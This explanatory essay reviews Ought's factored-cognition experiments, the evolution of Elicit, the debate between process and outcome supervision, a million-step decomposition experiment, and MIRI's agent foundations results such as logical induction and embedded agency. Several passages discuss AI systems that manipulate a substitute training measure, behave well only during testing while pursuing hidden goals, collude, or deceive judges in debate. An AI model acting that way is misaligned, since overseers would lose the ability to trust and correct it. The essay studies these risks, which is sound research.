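Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) argues that making good reasoning abundant requires automation because "human work is too expensive". This explains why Ought wanted to automate reasoning, but only indirectly why it had stopped the trials. Ought still counted factored cognition among the unproven methods that machines would probably need to surpass people at forecasting. Stuhlmüller later called Elicit the natural continuation of the human experiments. He wrote that language models had made it possible to do the work without human participants, and that a practical product had narrowed the gap between research assumptions and real use.

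These reasons are sensible, but they partly reflect hindsight. GPT-3, the language model that made such a product look realistic, came out in mid-2020. In 2019 Ought had only its predecessor, GPT-2, which it trained to split factual questions into parts for a web search. The system answered about 30% of them correctly. On questions that needed a numerical estimate, GPT-2 split the question the same way a human had 15% of the time. Ought called this weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising, which hardly explains why it gave up on human participants.

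### What people could not stand in for

The hours of human work required also limited what the trials could have shown. Ought's participants worked a combined 150 hours or so a week in October 2019, and a single tree like the transit example would have taken about 130 of them. With three people on every call, it would have taken more than two and a half weeks. The film-review arguments had one to five steps. None of Ought's experiments could show whether errors build up or cancel out over hundreds of steps, which the theory depends on.

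The participants stood in for copies of one model, but they had varied skills, worked irregular hours and needed time to learn shared habits. As Evans noted, the experiments involved no machine learning. They therefore could not show whether a model trained on the judges' decisions would improve, or whether a machine trained to deceive would find better tricks than volunteers playing malicious experts.

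For these reasons, a success would have been more informative than a failure. If volunteers with 650 characters of text had reliably caught a well-informed liar, the result would have been hard to dismiss. A failure could come from inexperience, clumsy software or a badly chosen task, and Ought never got far enough to rule these out. Stuhlmüller wrote during the trials that they were meant to get feedback on the setup and that the design was changing a lot from week to week. He thought scaling up any of the earlier versions would have been a mistake. He may well have been right, but because the design kept changing, the results could not be combined to answer the question.

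### The funder's questions

Open Philanthropy's 2018 follow-up questions began with hiring, at which Ought mostly succeeded, but slowly. By July 2018 it had considered 117 candidates and filled none of its full-time openings. Derek Elkins joined as a research engineer that November, and Saunders and Jungwon Byun, the chief operating officer, joined in 2019. Ought was still looking for an engineering lead when the trials were nearly over.

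Ought put a great deal of effort into building software. In less than two years it built Mosaic, Patchwork, Patchwork's successor Affable, and the relay software, and then began a second version of Mosaic because the first was poorly suited to its new experiments. In 2018 it had conceded that it should perhaps have worked out the concepts before building Mosaic. Some of this work succeeded on its own terms. Elkins used Affable to show that a person's answers to two small example questions were enough to automate every later evaluation in a simple programming language. But that is an unusually tidy domain, much like the toy problems on which Christiano and colleagues had tested amplification.

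Ought expanded its testing from almost nothing to a sizeable operation and recruited a board of ten academics to review its experimental methods. It developed a clearer account of where splitting fails and published a set of 2,722 judgments that others could use, but it did not demonstrate that factored cognition works. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a paper calling for experiments with people, cites the Factored Cognition project as previous work, and Barnes regularly commented on Ought's trials. This is evidence that other researchers were interested, but not that they built on the results.

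Ought's biggest change of plan, from producing answers to judging them, was well argued and came early enough to matter. In 2019, Open Philanthropy renewed its general support for another two years, and its technical advisor, Christiano, publicly called Ought "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment".

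## From Ought to Elicit, and the later tests of decomposition

After its trials with human participants, Ought looked for a task where people already wanted help with their reasoning, and it chose forecasting. Ought (2020) presented Elicit as a tool for judgmental forecasting, which relies on human judgment because there is too little data to train a statistical model. Business decisions often involve such forecasts. For example, a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertisements has to predict its revenue with and without them.

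A user who wanted to forecast the value of SpaceX in 2030 could enter probabilities for a few ranges. Elicit turned these into a complete probability curve and showed other probabilities that followed from it, and the user corrected whatever looked wrong. Users could also split a question into smaller ones and attach notes. They did nearly all the reasoning at this stage, but Ought planned for Elicit to learn from the steps they recorded until it could suggest whole breakdowns of a question for users to check part by part. Ought called this "a proving ground for aligned delegation". Long-range forecasts suited the purpose because their results arrive too late to train on, but the same delay made it hard to tell whether Elicit improved them.

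Ought then decided that, for many questions, forecasters needed good research more than they needed forecasting software. In 2021 it rebuilt Elicit as an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. The new Elicit suggested sub-questions, searched for relevant papers, answered each question from the papers' abstracts and combined the answers into a summary. About 1,500 people used it each month when Ought described its plans for 2022.

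### Supervising the process

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* explains how a literature tool was supposed to help with alignment. It distinguishes outcome-based systems, which developers train as a whole on their final results, from process-based systems, which developers build from steps that people understand and supervise directly. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two.

For example, a company could train an AI business advisor on past product launches and hiring decisions, rewarding whatever raised profits. It could instead train the advisor to imitate decisions that a well-informed supervisor considers good before seeing the results. A mixed system would imitate the supervisor but let an opaque prediction model choose among options that look equally good.

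*The spectrum* (2022), Ought's longer version of the argument, gives two reasons to prefer supervising the process, and the transit question illustrates both. The results of a long-term decision arrive too late to use in training, and a system trained on a substitute measure may learn to manipulate that measure. The system has less room to do this if people understand what each component is for and train each one only to do its job well.

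Dividing a system into labeled parts is not enough to make it understandable. Ought's example was MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three networks predicts how the game will develop and so appears to be a model of the game. Because training adjusts all three networks together to win, this one may learn anything that helps MuZero win, whether or not it corresponds to the game in a way people could follow.

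This example also shows why process-based systems are hard to keep. Developers can nearly always improve the score of a system with meaningful parts by adjusting all the parts together, but the parts then lose their meanings. Ought admitted that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where structured systems had fallen far behind. It still thought process-based systems were ahead in 2022, because most software used little machine learning. That was a weak reason for optimism, since much of this software had understandable parts only because machine learning could not yet do its job.

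### Doubts about the product

In the discussion of a 2021 review of AI alignment charities, one reader was confused about how Ought's work was still relevant, because Ought had won early support for testing Christiano's ideas but Elicit did not feel much like alignment work. Stuhlmüller replied that Elicit was Ought's bet on decomposition and would show whether systems made of understandable steps could keep up with systems trained as a whole. He also argued that better tools for research and policy would help society manage advanced AI.

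The first argument is specific to Ought, but it holds only if Elicit works by decomposition and someone compares it with the alternative. The second argument could be made for any good research tool, including an ordinary search engine.

Others worried that Elicit might do harm. A reader of Ought's 2022 plans thought better planning tools would also help careless or selfish people, and asked whether Ought should concentrate on safe systems instead of a widely used product. Ought answered that if Elicit was useful enough to noticeably speed up AI development, it would also be very useful for safety research. This answer shows that the benefits and harms would grow together, but not that the benefits would be larger. If most users who work on AI are trying to make it more powerful, a tool that helps all users equally mainly helps them. Ought said it would focus on supporting safety researchers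 and admitted it was not yet doing this very well.

In August 2022 another questioner asked why the small models inside Elicit could not be misaligned. Ought replied that small models with narrow tasks and little memory have less room to hide knowledge from people, and that developers can more easily check whether each one does its job. It did not expect to avoid training on outcomes entirely, but thought any reduction would help. It also said its long-term case for safety did not depend on Elicit only giving advice, because with very advanced AI there is little difference between advising and acting.

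### Questions about clinical trials

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a clinical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who received the real treatment. Elicit might split this into questions about the participants and the researchers. The question about participants leads to another, whether there was a placebo. To answer that, a model only has to check one paragraph at a time for a mention of a placebo.

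*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought developed such trees. A developer starts with a very simple version and runs it on papers for which experts have written the correct answers. The developer then looks through a record of every model call to find the step that failed, and fixes it by splitting it further, supplying more text or rewording the instructions. The cycle repeats until the results are good enough or time runs out.

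Elicit's method at the time ranked the paragraphs of a paper by relevance and gave only the top one to an OpenAI language model. The table compares this method with the best version Ought reached, on papers Ought had set aside for testing.

| Task | Answers tested | Elicit's existing method | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
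| List the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Say how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, but they came mostly from giving the model more of the paper. When the question was how well participants kept to the treatment, 80% of the old method's errors were reports that the paper had no information when it did. Each time, the single paragraph the method had selected did not contain the answer. The best version selected several paragraphs and gave the model examples of good answers. This is a rather shallow decomposition, and it is less useful for language models that can read a whole paper at once.

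Ought built two procedures for the placebo question and combined them. One followed a human reader's reasoning by identifying the groups in the trial, describing each one and checking whether any had received a placebo. The other asked about every paragraph separately and combined the answers. Nearly all the improvement came from the paragraph method. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" also reached 94%, only two trials fewer than the full system. The word search scored only 10% on describing the placebo, where wording varies more.

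Adding steps could also lower accuracy. Better paragraph selection raised accuracy at listing trial groups from 55% to 78%, but accuracy fell to 70% when Ought added a step to remove unnecessary paragraphs. The extra step sometimes discarded text the model needed.

Ought could find these faults because it had the right answers. It examined the process but used the outcomes to decide which process to keep. That is a sensible way to build a product, but Ought's original argument concerned questions whose answers nobody can check for decades. For those questions, the workflow would need another way to tell a good decomposition from a bad one. Reppert and colleagues also expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless developers got much better tools for building process-based systems.

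### Elicit as a company

When Elicit became a separate company in September 2023, Ought expected to do very little itself for the next few years. Its board thought the sale was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, since Elicit could now raise money from investors. The board also thought the sale was financially prudent because of Ought's stake in the company. Ought might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors.

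Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users in August 2022 and, by its own count, more than 200,000 at the spin-off. That number had doubled by early 2025. In October 2026, Elicit advertised on its home page that over five million researchers trusted it, but this is not a monthly figure and cannot be compared with the earlier ones. Users can search 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, have Elicit screen studies for a systematic review, or give a whole project to a research agent that collects evidence and writes reports. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes how the agent can also repeat work on a schedule, such as updating a summary of cancer therapies every Monday.

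Elicit seems to be a good search tool, though not a complete one. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026), which reports the company's own test, found that Elicit's first 50 results contained 60.3% of the relevant papers on a biomedical benchmark, compared with 40.3% for the best of four web search services. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects evaluations of such tools, a larger share of Elicit's results are relevant than in the searches behind finished evidence reviews, but Elicit misses more studies. Elicit's results have also varied when people repeated the same search, and people still need to check the data it extracts from papers.

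Part of Ought's original purpose remains in Elicit's stated mission. When it raised money in 2025, Elicit wrote that AI could reshape the global economy as early as 2027 and that institutions lacked the tools to gather evidence and make decisions during such a change. This is Stuhlmüller's second argument from 2021, that better reasoning helps society manage AI. Neither this announcement nor the one from 2023 presents Elicit as a test of whether decomposition makes AI safer. On its website, Ought still describes building products as one of the best ways to have an impact on AI safety, and asks for donations to its alignment work.

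Elicit links each claim in its reports to sentences in the sources, so users can check much of its work. But these links would be useful no matter how the developers had trained the underlying models.

### Early results with language models

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun testing decomposition with language models. Reppert and colleagues describe how Jeff Wu and others, including Christiano, trained GPT-3 in 2021 to summarize short sections of books, then to summarize those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could give feedback on the summary of a section without reading the rest of the book. Books suit this method because they are already divided into sections, but the first round of summaries can leave out a detail that seems minor in an early chapter and matters later.

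The same review reports that models can have difficulty combining the answers to sub-questions. Ofir Press and colleagues found that a model still got around 40% of full questions wrong when it had answered all their sub-questions correctly. The gap narrowed when the model wrote out follow-up questions and answered them before giving its final answer. Ought's human judges had similarly failed to notice that four subclaims did not together establish the main claim.

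Decomposition can also make a model's reasoning more faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. The reasoning a model writes out before answering may have no influence on the answer. Reppert and colleagues suggested passing the written reasoning to a separate model call that lacks the information to solve the problem without it. If that call gets the answer right, the reasoning must have contributed. The drawback is that the second call cannot correct a mistake by going back to the original problem.

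### A million steps

The most impressive test of decomposition so far is the Towers of Hanoi run by Meyerson and colleagues. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models tested by 2025 usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the entire solution.

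Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to separate calls of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the vote picks the right one with probability

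p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose the model makes one error in every thousand moves. Without voting, it has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as the researchers did, raises it to about 99.9%. Each vote added to the required lead cuts the error rate per step roughly a thousandfold, so much longer tasks need only slightly larger leads.

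Voting works this well only when the steps are small. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves at the same error rate per move, it would get all of them right about once in 22,000 attempts. The whole solution would then cost more than 10,000 times as much, by the researchers' formula. This is the best quantitative argument yet for Ought's intuition that small pieces of work are easier to make reliable than large ones.

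The calculation assumes independent errors, but some positions confused the model repeatedly, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers found that answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and that badly formatted answers were also a sign of confusion. They discarded both kinds instead of trying to repair them. This barely changed the average error rate, but the first two votes on a move were both wrong less often.

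The puzzle does not test the hardest parts of factored cognition. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve it, and they chose it to measure reliability over many steps. They supplied both the strategy and the split into moves. They call this kind of work execution and distinguish it from insight, which includes finding the strategy. In preliminary experiments, they let models propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They left broader tests for later and did not know whether every important problem has a usable split, the same doubt Wentworth raised about HCH.

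*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why the combination works. In its model, splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can push the error rate of a deep network of agents close to zero. The model covers agents that fail to deliver an answer, but not debates between language models, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Alignment researchers worry most about these persuasive errors, and the Hanoi experiment did not test them either, because no model in it had an incentive to deceive the others.

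Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless expect safety benefits much like those Ought hoped for. They argue that a model that sees only one small step is easier to restrict and audit, that several models working separately would find it harder to collude, and that small models may be less dangerous to begin with. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment measured only whether the moves were correct.

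### The success of training on outcomes

Supervising steps did have some early success in training. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared feedback on every step of a solution with feedback on only the final result. Feedback on steps led to significantly better performance on a set of math problems, even when the researchers judged only the final answers. But a single model wrote each solution and could see the whole problem. The result therefore supports checking a model's steps, but it is little evidence about giving those steps to workers who see only a fragment. In an earlier comparison, which Reppert and colleagues also review, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps made the reasoning more correct but required more labeling.

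Training on outcomes has a great advantage in labeling. A computer can check the final answer to many mathematics problems, or run a program against tests, at almost no cost, so developers can reward a model over millions of attempts without anyone reading its reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model of January 2025 largely this way, and training on checkable results has since become a standard way to build strong reasoning models. These models break problems into steps, but they learn for themselves which steps lead to a rewarded answer.

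Ought had hoped that process-based systems would stay competitive, but in mathematics and programming they did not. Its safety argument is harder to judge from this result, because outcomes in those fields are quick and easy to check. Ought was mainly concerned with long-range forecasts, policy and alignment research, where outcomes are slow or hard to check. A model that does well on checkable problems may also do well on these questions, but its score on the checkable problems does not show whether it will.

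Decomposition is also still used in ordinary engineering. Meyerson and colleagues observe that companies increasingly divide tasks among small, specialized models because this is cheaper and more reliable. A company with that motive will stop dividing tasks as soon as a single model does the work better, whereas Ought wanted understandable steps even when they reduced performance somewhat.

Another form of process supervision does not need factored cognition. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* discusses a version from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who got the idea mainly from Christiano. It has the more modest aim of avoiding accidentally rewarding an AI system for dangerous behavior. A supervisor rewards each action according to how good it looks in advance, and the system earns nothing extra if the action later produces a high score. Since January 2025 this approach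 has also been called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The supervisor still has to recognize a bad plan before the system carries it out, but nobody has to split the plan into questions that isolated workers can answer.

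## What MIRI's agent foundations research produced

MIRI's agent foundations researchers wanted to work out what good reasoning is before anyone built a powerful AI system. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the program and listed six topics. Four concerned how a reliable agent can model its world, make decisions, handle uncertainty about mathematics and trust its successors. The other two were how to design systems that tolerate their makers' mistakes and how to specify what an AI system should value. MIRI thought smarter-than-human systems might be many decades away, but expected the problems to be hard enough to justify an early start.

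MIRI's researchers wanted their work to produce "deconfusion", which MIRI (2018) explains as reaching the point where people can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gave infinity as an example. The best mathematicians of 1700 got confused when they tried to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Students today can avoid this confusion because Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts that anyone can learn. Yudkowsky compared alignment to an attempt to land on the Moon by people who do not yet have calculus or Newton's laws.

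### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and acts only after it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It considers handing the plant to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The successor will face situations the first system cannot foresee, so the first system cannot check each action in advance. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to visiting a new city, where you plan the route but not each step and trust your later self to work out the rest.

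The first system might reason like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The trouble is in the second line. The first system has only T to reason with, and T cannot establish its own reliability. Löb's theorem, from 1955, makes this exact. Writing □P for "T proves P", it states that for any sentence P

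□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", then T also proves P. Suppose the first system, reasoning in T, could prove that implication for every sentence. It could then prove it for "0 = 1", so T would prove that 0 = 1, and from that contradiction the system could prove any action safe. If T is consistent, the first system can vouch for the successor's proof of a sentence only when T already proves that sentence, which is little help with decisions the first system cannot foresee.

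This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. One way around it is to give the first system an extra axiom stating that T is reliable. It can then trust a successor that uses T alone, but that successor can trust only a system with still weaker axioms, so the axioms get weaker with every upgrade. Dropping the demand for proof causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes, and trusts its future self without a reason. Each day it can leave the job for the next, so it never presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox, and they wanted a theory that avoids both failures.

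By 2019 MIRI had only limited solutions, which covered agents that accept any option above a set threshold but not agents that look for the best one. Soares had reported in 2018 that he had come across a solution to the original version of the problem while working on something else, and that a paper would be out "eventually". In March 2025, *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, still described Löb's theorem as a significant obstacle for agents that reason by proof.

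Work on the Löbian obstacle has not helped anyone align an actual AI system, partly because today's systems do not prove that an action is safe before they take it. Stuart Armstrong, an associate of MIRI, also pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The obstacle does rule out one appealing approach to safe self-improvement, in which a system that requires proofs passes the same standard on to its successors. It matters much less for a system that cannot rewrite its own learning procedure.

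### Prices for unproved mathematics

An agent that cannot prove everything it needs has to treat some mathematical claims as probable. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Any statement implies a true mathematical fact, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues looked for a standard that a reasoner with limited computing time could meet.

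MIRI's 2016 paper "Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. A slow, reliable process publishes new theorems every day, and computer programs called traders buy and sell shares based on the prices. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. The trader makes 50 cents on every share, so its total profit grows without limit.

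| End of day | Shares held | Total paid | Possible gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 to +$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5 | +$5 |
| 100 | 100 | $50 | +$50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500 | +$500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its gains have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploiting the market. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Efficient traders may win money from a logical inductor, but they cannot win without limit while risking only a fixed amount. The market must therefore move the price of "1 + 1 = 2" toward $1.

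A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" can be proved, but neither A nor B can be proved on its own. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, the trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents. Together they are worth at least $1, because at least one of the sentences must be true. If those prices stayed available, the trader could repeat the purchase forever. The market's prices therefore have to reflect the logical connection between A and B, even though no proof will ever settle either one.

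*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the result, explains the general argument simply. If an efficient method can find a pattern in mathematics that the prices do not reflect, a trader can use the method to exploit the market. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore come to reflect every such pattern. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For all large enough n, the inductor assigns a high probability by day n to the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program on that input would take millions of days. If nobody can find a pattern in the late digits of π, the inductor settles on about 10% for the claim that a given digit is a 7.

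Sentences about the market itself can make it hard to find a stable price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the sentence is true and traders should buy it, but at 60 cents it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change, which guarantees a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell. Each day, their algorithm combines a larger set of traders into one and sets prices at which this combined trader makes no trades.

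"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and proves that it works for any process that publishes theorems. The paper lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in such reasoning, and the algorithm has the first 12. For example, its probabilities become fully consistent in the limit, it has accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and it expects its later beliefs to be better. It cannot have the thirteenth, which is growing certain of a general claim as examples accumulate, because no computable method can have that property and also be consistent in the limit.

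The logical induction algorithm is extremely slow, and there is no general way to calculate how long its prices take to become good. It also cannot focus its computation on one question, such as a conjecture that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They hoped that faster methods might use the idea of traders that correct one another's inconsistencies, but did not test this. No developer is known to have used a logical inductor to align an AI system. Logical induction is still the strongest of MIRI's results, because it turned a vague old question into a precise standard and showed that a program can meet it. Soares made a modest claim for it, writing that it gives a clue about why people say "probably" in mathematics and that AI systems might well reason in a similar way.

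### Agents inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant grouped the separate problems under the name embedded agency, which they explain by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same material as everything around her. Existing theory describes agents like Alexei fairly well. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, but it is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of those environments. MIRI wanted an equally clear account of agents like Emmy.

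| Sub-problem | What Emmy needs to know |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | How to compare actions when her own choice is just another fact about the world |
| Embedded world-models | How to model a world larger than she is |
| Robust delegation | How to build or become something more intelligent that keeps her goals |
| Subsystem alignment | How to keep her own parts from working against her |

The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent that reasons about its own program can make a bad decision. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it proves that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If there were a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", the agent would find it and take the $5.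 The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the sentence has a proof, so the agent takes the $5, although it would have taken the $10 if it had stopped searching before finding the proof.

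Although nobody expects a real system to make exactly this mistake, the example shows that there is no good definition of "what would happen if I acted differently" for an agent that can predict its own action. Using probabilities does not solve this problem, because calculating the expected value of an action with probability zero involves dividing by zero.

The usual theory of learning a world-model starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. Its guarantees generally depend on the true world being on the list. Emmy's mind is smaller than the world she is modeling, so her list cannot contain a complete description of it, and she loses those guarantees.

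Demski and Garrabrant class both the Löbian obstacle and Goodhart's law as problems of robust delegation. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a partial remedy for Goodhart's law, is an agent that chooses at random from the best fraction f of a trusted set of actions. If the agent overestimates actions in the set by at most c on average, it overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.1 points, choosing from the top 10% limits the average overestimate to 1 point, and choosing from the top 1% limits it to 10. But nobody knows where the trusted set should come from, and the agent has no particular reason to build successors that follow the same rule.

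Subsystem alignment is the sub-problem closest to modern AI, because gradient descent is a search that may find a network with its own goals that behaves well only during testing. Demski and Garrabrant show the limits of testing with a simple case in which a program should print only ones and a single zero would be a disaster. If you cannot read the code, the number of ones you need to see to be certain that no zero will follow grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. This is a worst case, and real tests can still find many faults, but it explains why MIRI did not want to rely on testing alone.

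*Embedded Agency* is a survey, and all four sub-problems remained open when it appeared. Evan Hubinger and colleagues worked out the account of subsystems that pursue their own goals in detail in 2019. Its terms became common in alignment research, but it has not provided a method that has made a system safe.

MIRI's researchers also developed several broader frameworks. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, so two identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma would cooperate. MIRI (2020) named two others as its most interesting public work that year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, models how an agent can learn when its hypotheses may not include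 the true world. Each framework makes some problems easier to state precisely, but none has become a working method for aligning AI systems.

### A reply from the researchers

Demski and Garrabrant answered the complaint about usefulness by saying they worried that developers would build very powerful systems with confused ideas about what an agent is, and they doubted that ordinary work on capabilities would clear up the confusion. They did not expect future AI systems to run on formal logic, or to cause a disaster by being bad at imagining alternatives. They compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote that without the idea of deconfusion, most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

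The reply is fair to the papers, in which MIRI never promised tools. It also makes success very hard for outsiders to judge. Experts, such as those Open Philanthropy asked to review MIRI's papers, can check a proof, but they cannot easily tell whether a concept will matter to engineers ten years later. Soares pointed to Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism James Clerk Maxwell later turned into equations. Such examples show that this kind of work can succeed, but not how often it does. Soares also wrote that conversations about AI risk had become far less confused since 1998. That may be true, but much of the improvement came from informal argument, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so it is weak evidence that the mathematics was useful.

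Outsiders can judge the program by one goal MIRI set itself, which was to resolve enough confusion for developers to think clearly about the risks of AI before it became dangerous. So far the program has fallen short. Soares had warned that developers might reach very capable AI by trial and error, as evolution produced the human brain, and they have since made much progress that way without a theory of embedded agents. MIRI changed direction in 2017 partly because it sensed that time was short.

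### The mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Work on these problems continued after MIRI's agent foundations team closed in 2024. Demski and colleagues returned to the problem of trusting a successor, this time with agents that weigh probabilities. They say an agent's properties "tile" if the agent never wants to change them, by analogy with a pattern of tiles that repeats across a floor. They studied updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

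A thought experiment shows why an agent might want to change itself. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and considers only what happens from then on refuses, since paying only loses money. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, so the same agent would have wanted to become one that pays. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy it would have chosen before the toss.

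Demski and colleagues proved that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on how it behaves. They found this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later self. They also proved a version for an agent that decides case by case, but it needs much stronger assumptions. It assumes that each self-modification can change only one response, and that the agent knows how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

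Demski and colleagues would like the agent in their theory to have a logical inductor's beliefs, so that it can be unsure about mathematics. This fails for two reasons. The theory judges policies by the agent's earliest beliefs, and an inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for those judgments. On any given day, the inductor also assigns probabilities to only a limited list of sentences, none of them long enough to describe its full set of beliefs. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with the second problem. Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches and write that such results have "a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice. The theorems still go further than MIRI's earlier ones by covering agents that look for the best option.

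AI systems that prove theorems could help with the parts of this research that are already precise. For example, Demski and colleagues suspect that the limit of one changed response per self-modification could be much looser, and a prover could try to confirm this. Other parts are not yet precise enough for a prover. Garrabrant and colleagues noted in 2016 that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to uncertainty about mathematics, and in 2025 Demski and colleagues were still looking for the right definition of an "observation" for an agent that learns by thinking. A prover can show what follows from a definition and quickly expose a bad one, but someone still has to judge whether the definition captures the original problem.

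In a related idea from programming language research, Nada Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that programs able to inspect and rewrite themselves should have to supply a proof with every change. Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes self-modifying programs worth another look, and that such proofs could support new ways of organizing self-improving systems. If the program that checks the proofs never changes, Löb's theorem need not be an obstacle, because the self-modifying program only has to satisfy the checker, not prove that its own axioms are reliable. People would still have to trust the checker and decide which properties the proofs should guarantee.

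## MIRI's undisclosed research, 2017 to 2020

In early 2017, MIRI's senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work about as well as people, might arrive sooner than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists AlphaGo among the reasons. This program had overtaken the best human Go players using fairly ordinary techniques, which suggested that developers might need fewer new ideas than MIRI had assumed. The staff still saw a medium-to-high chance that nobody would build AGI by 2035, but they put more weight on earlier dates. Only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up agent foundations, and MIRI now began a second line of research that software engineers could join.

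### A replacement for gradient descent

MIRI believed that a powerful system built on principles like those of current machine learning would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made it much more robust. In its 2018 account of the new research, MIRI named three themes:

1. New low-level foundations for optimization, as widely applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start for transparency and alignment.
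2. Parts of cognition that people can understand as cognition.
3. Software experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computer environment.

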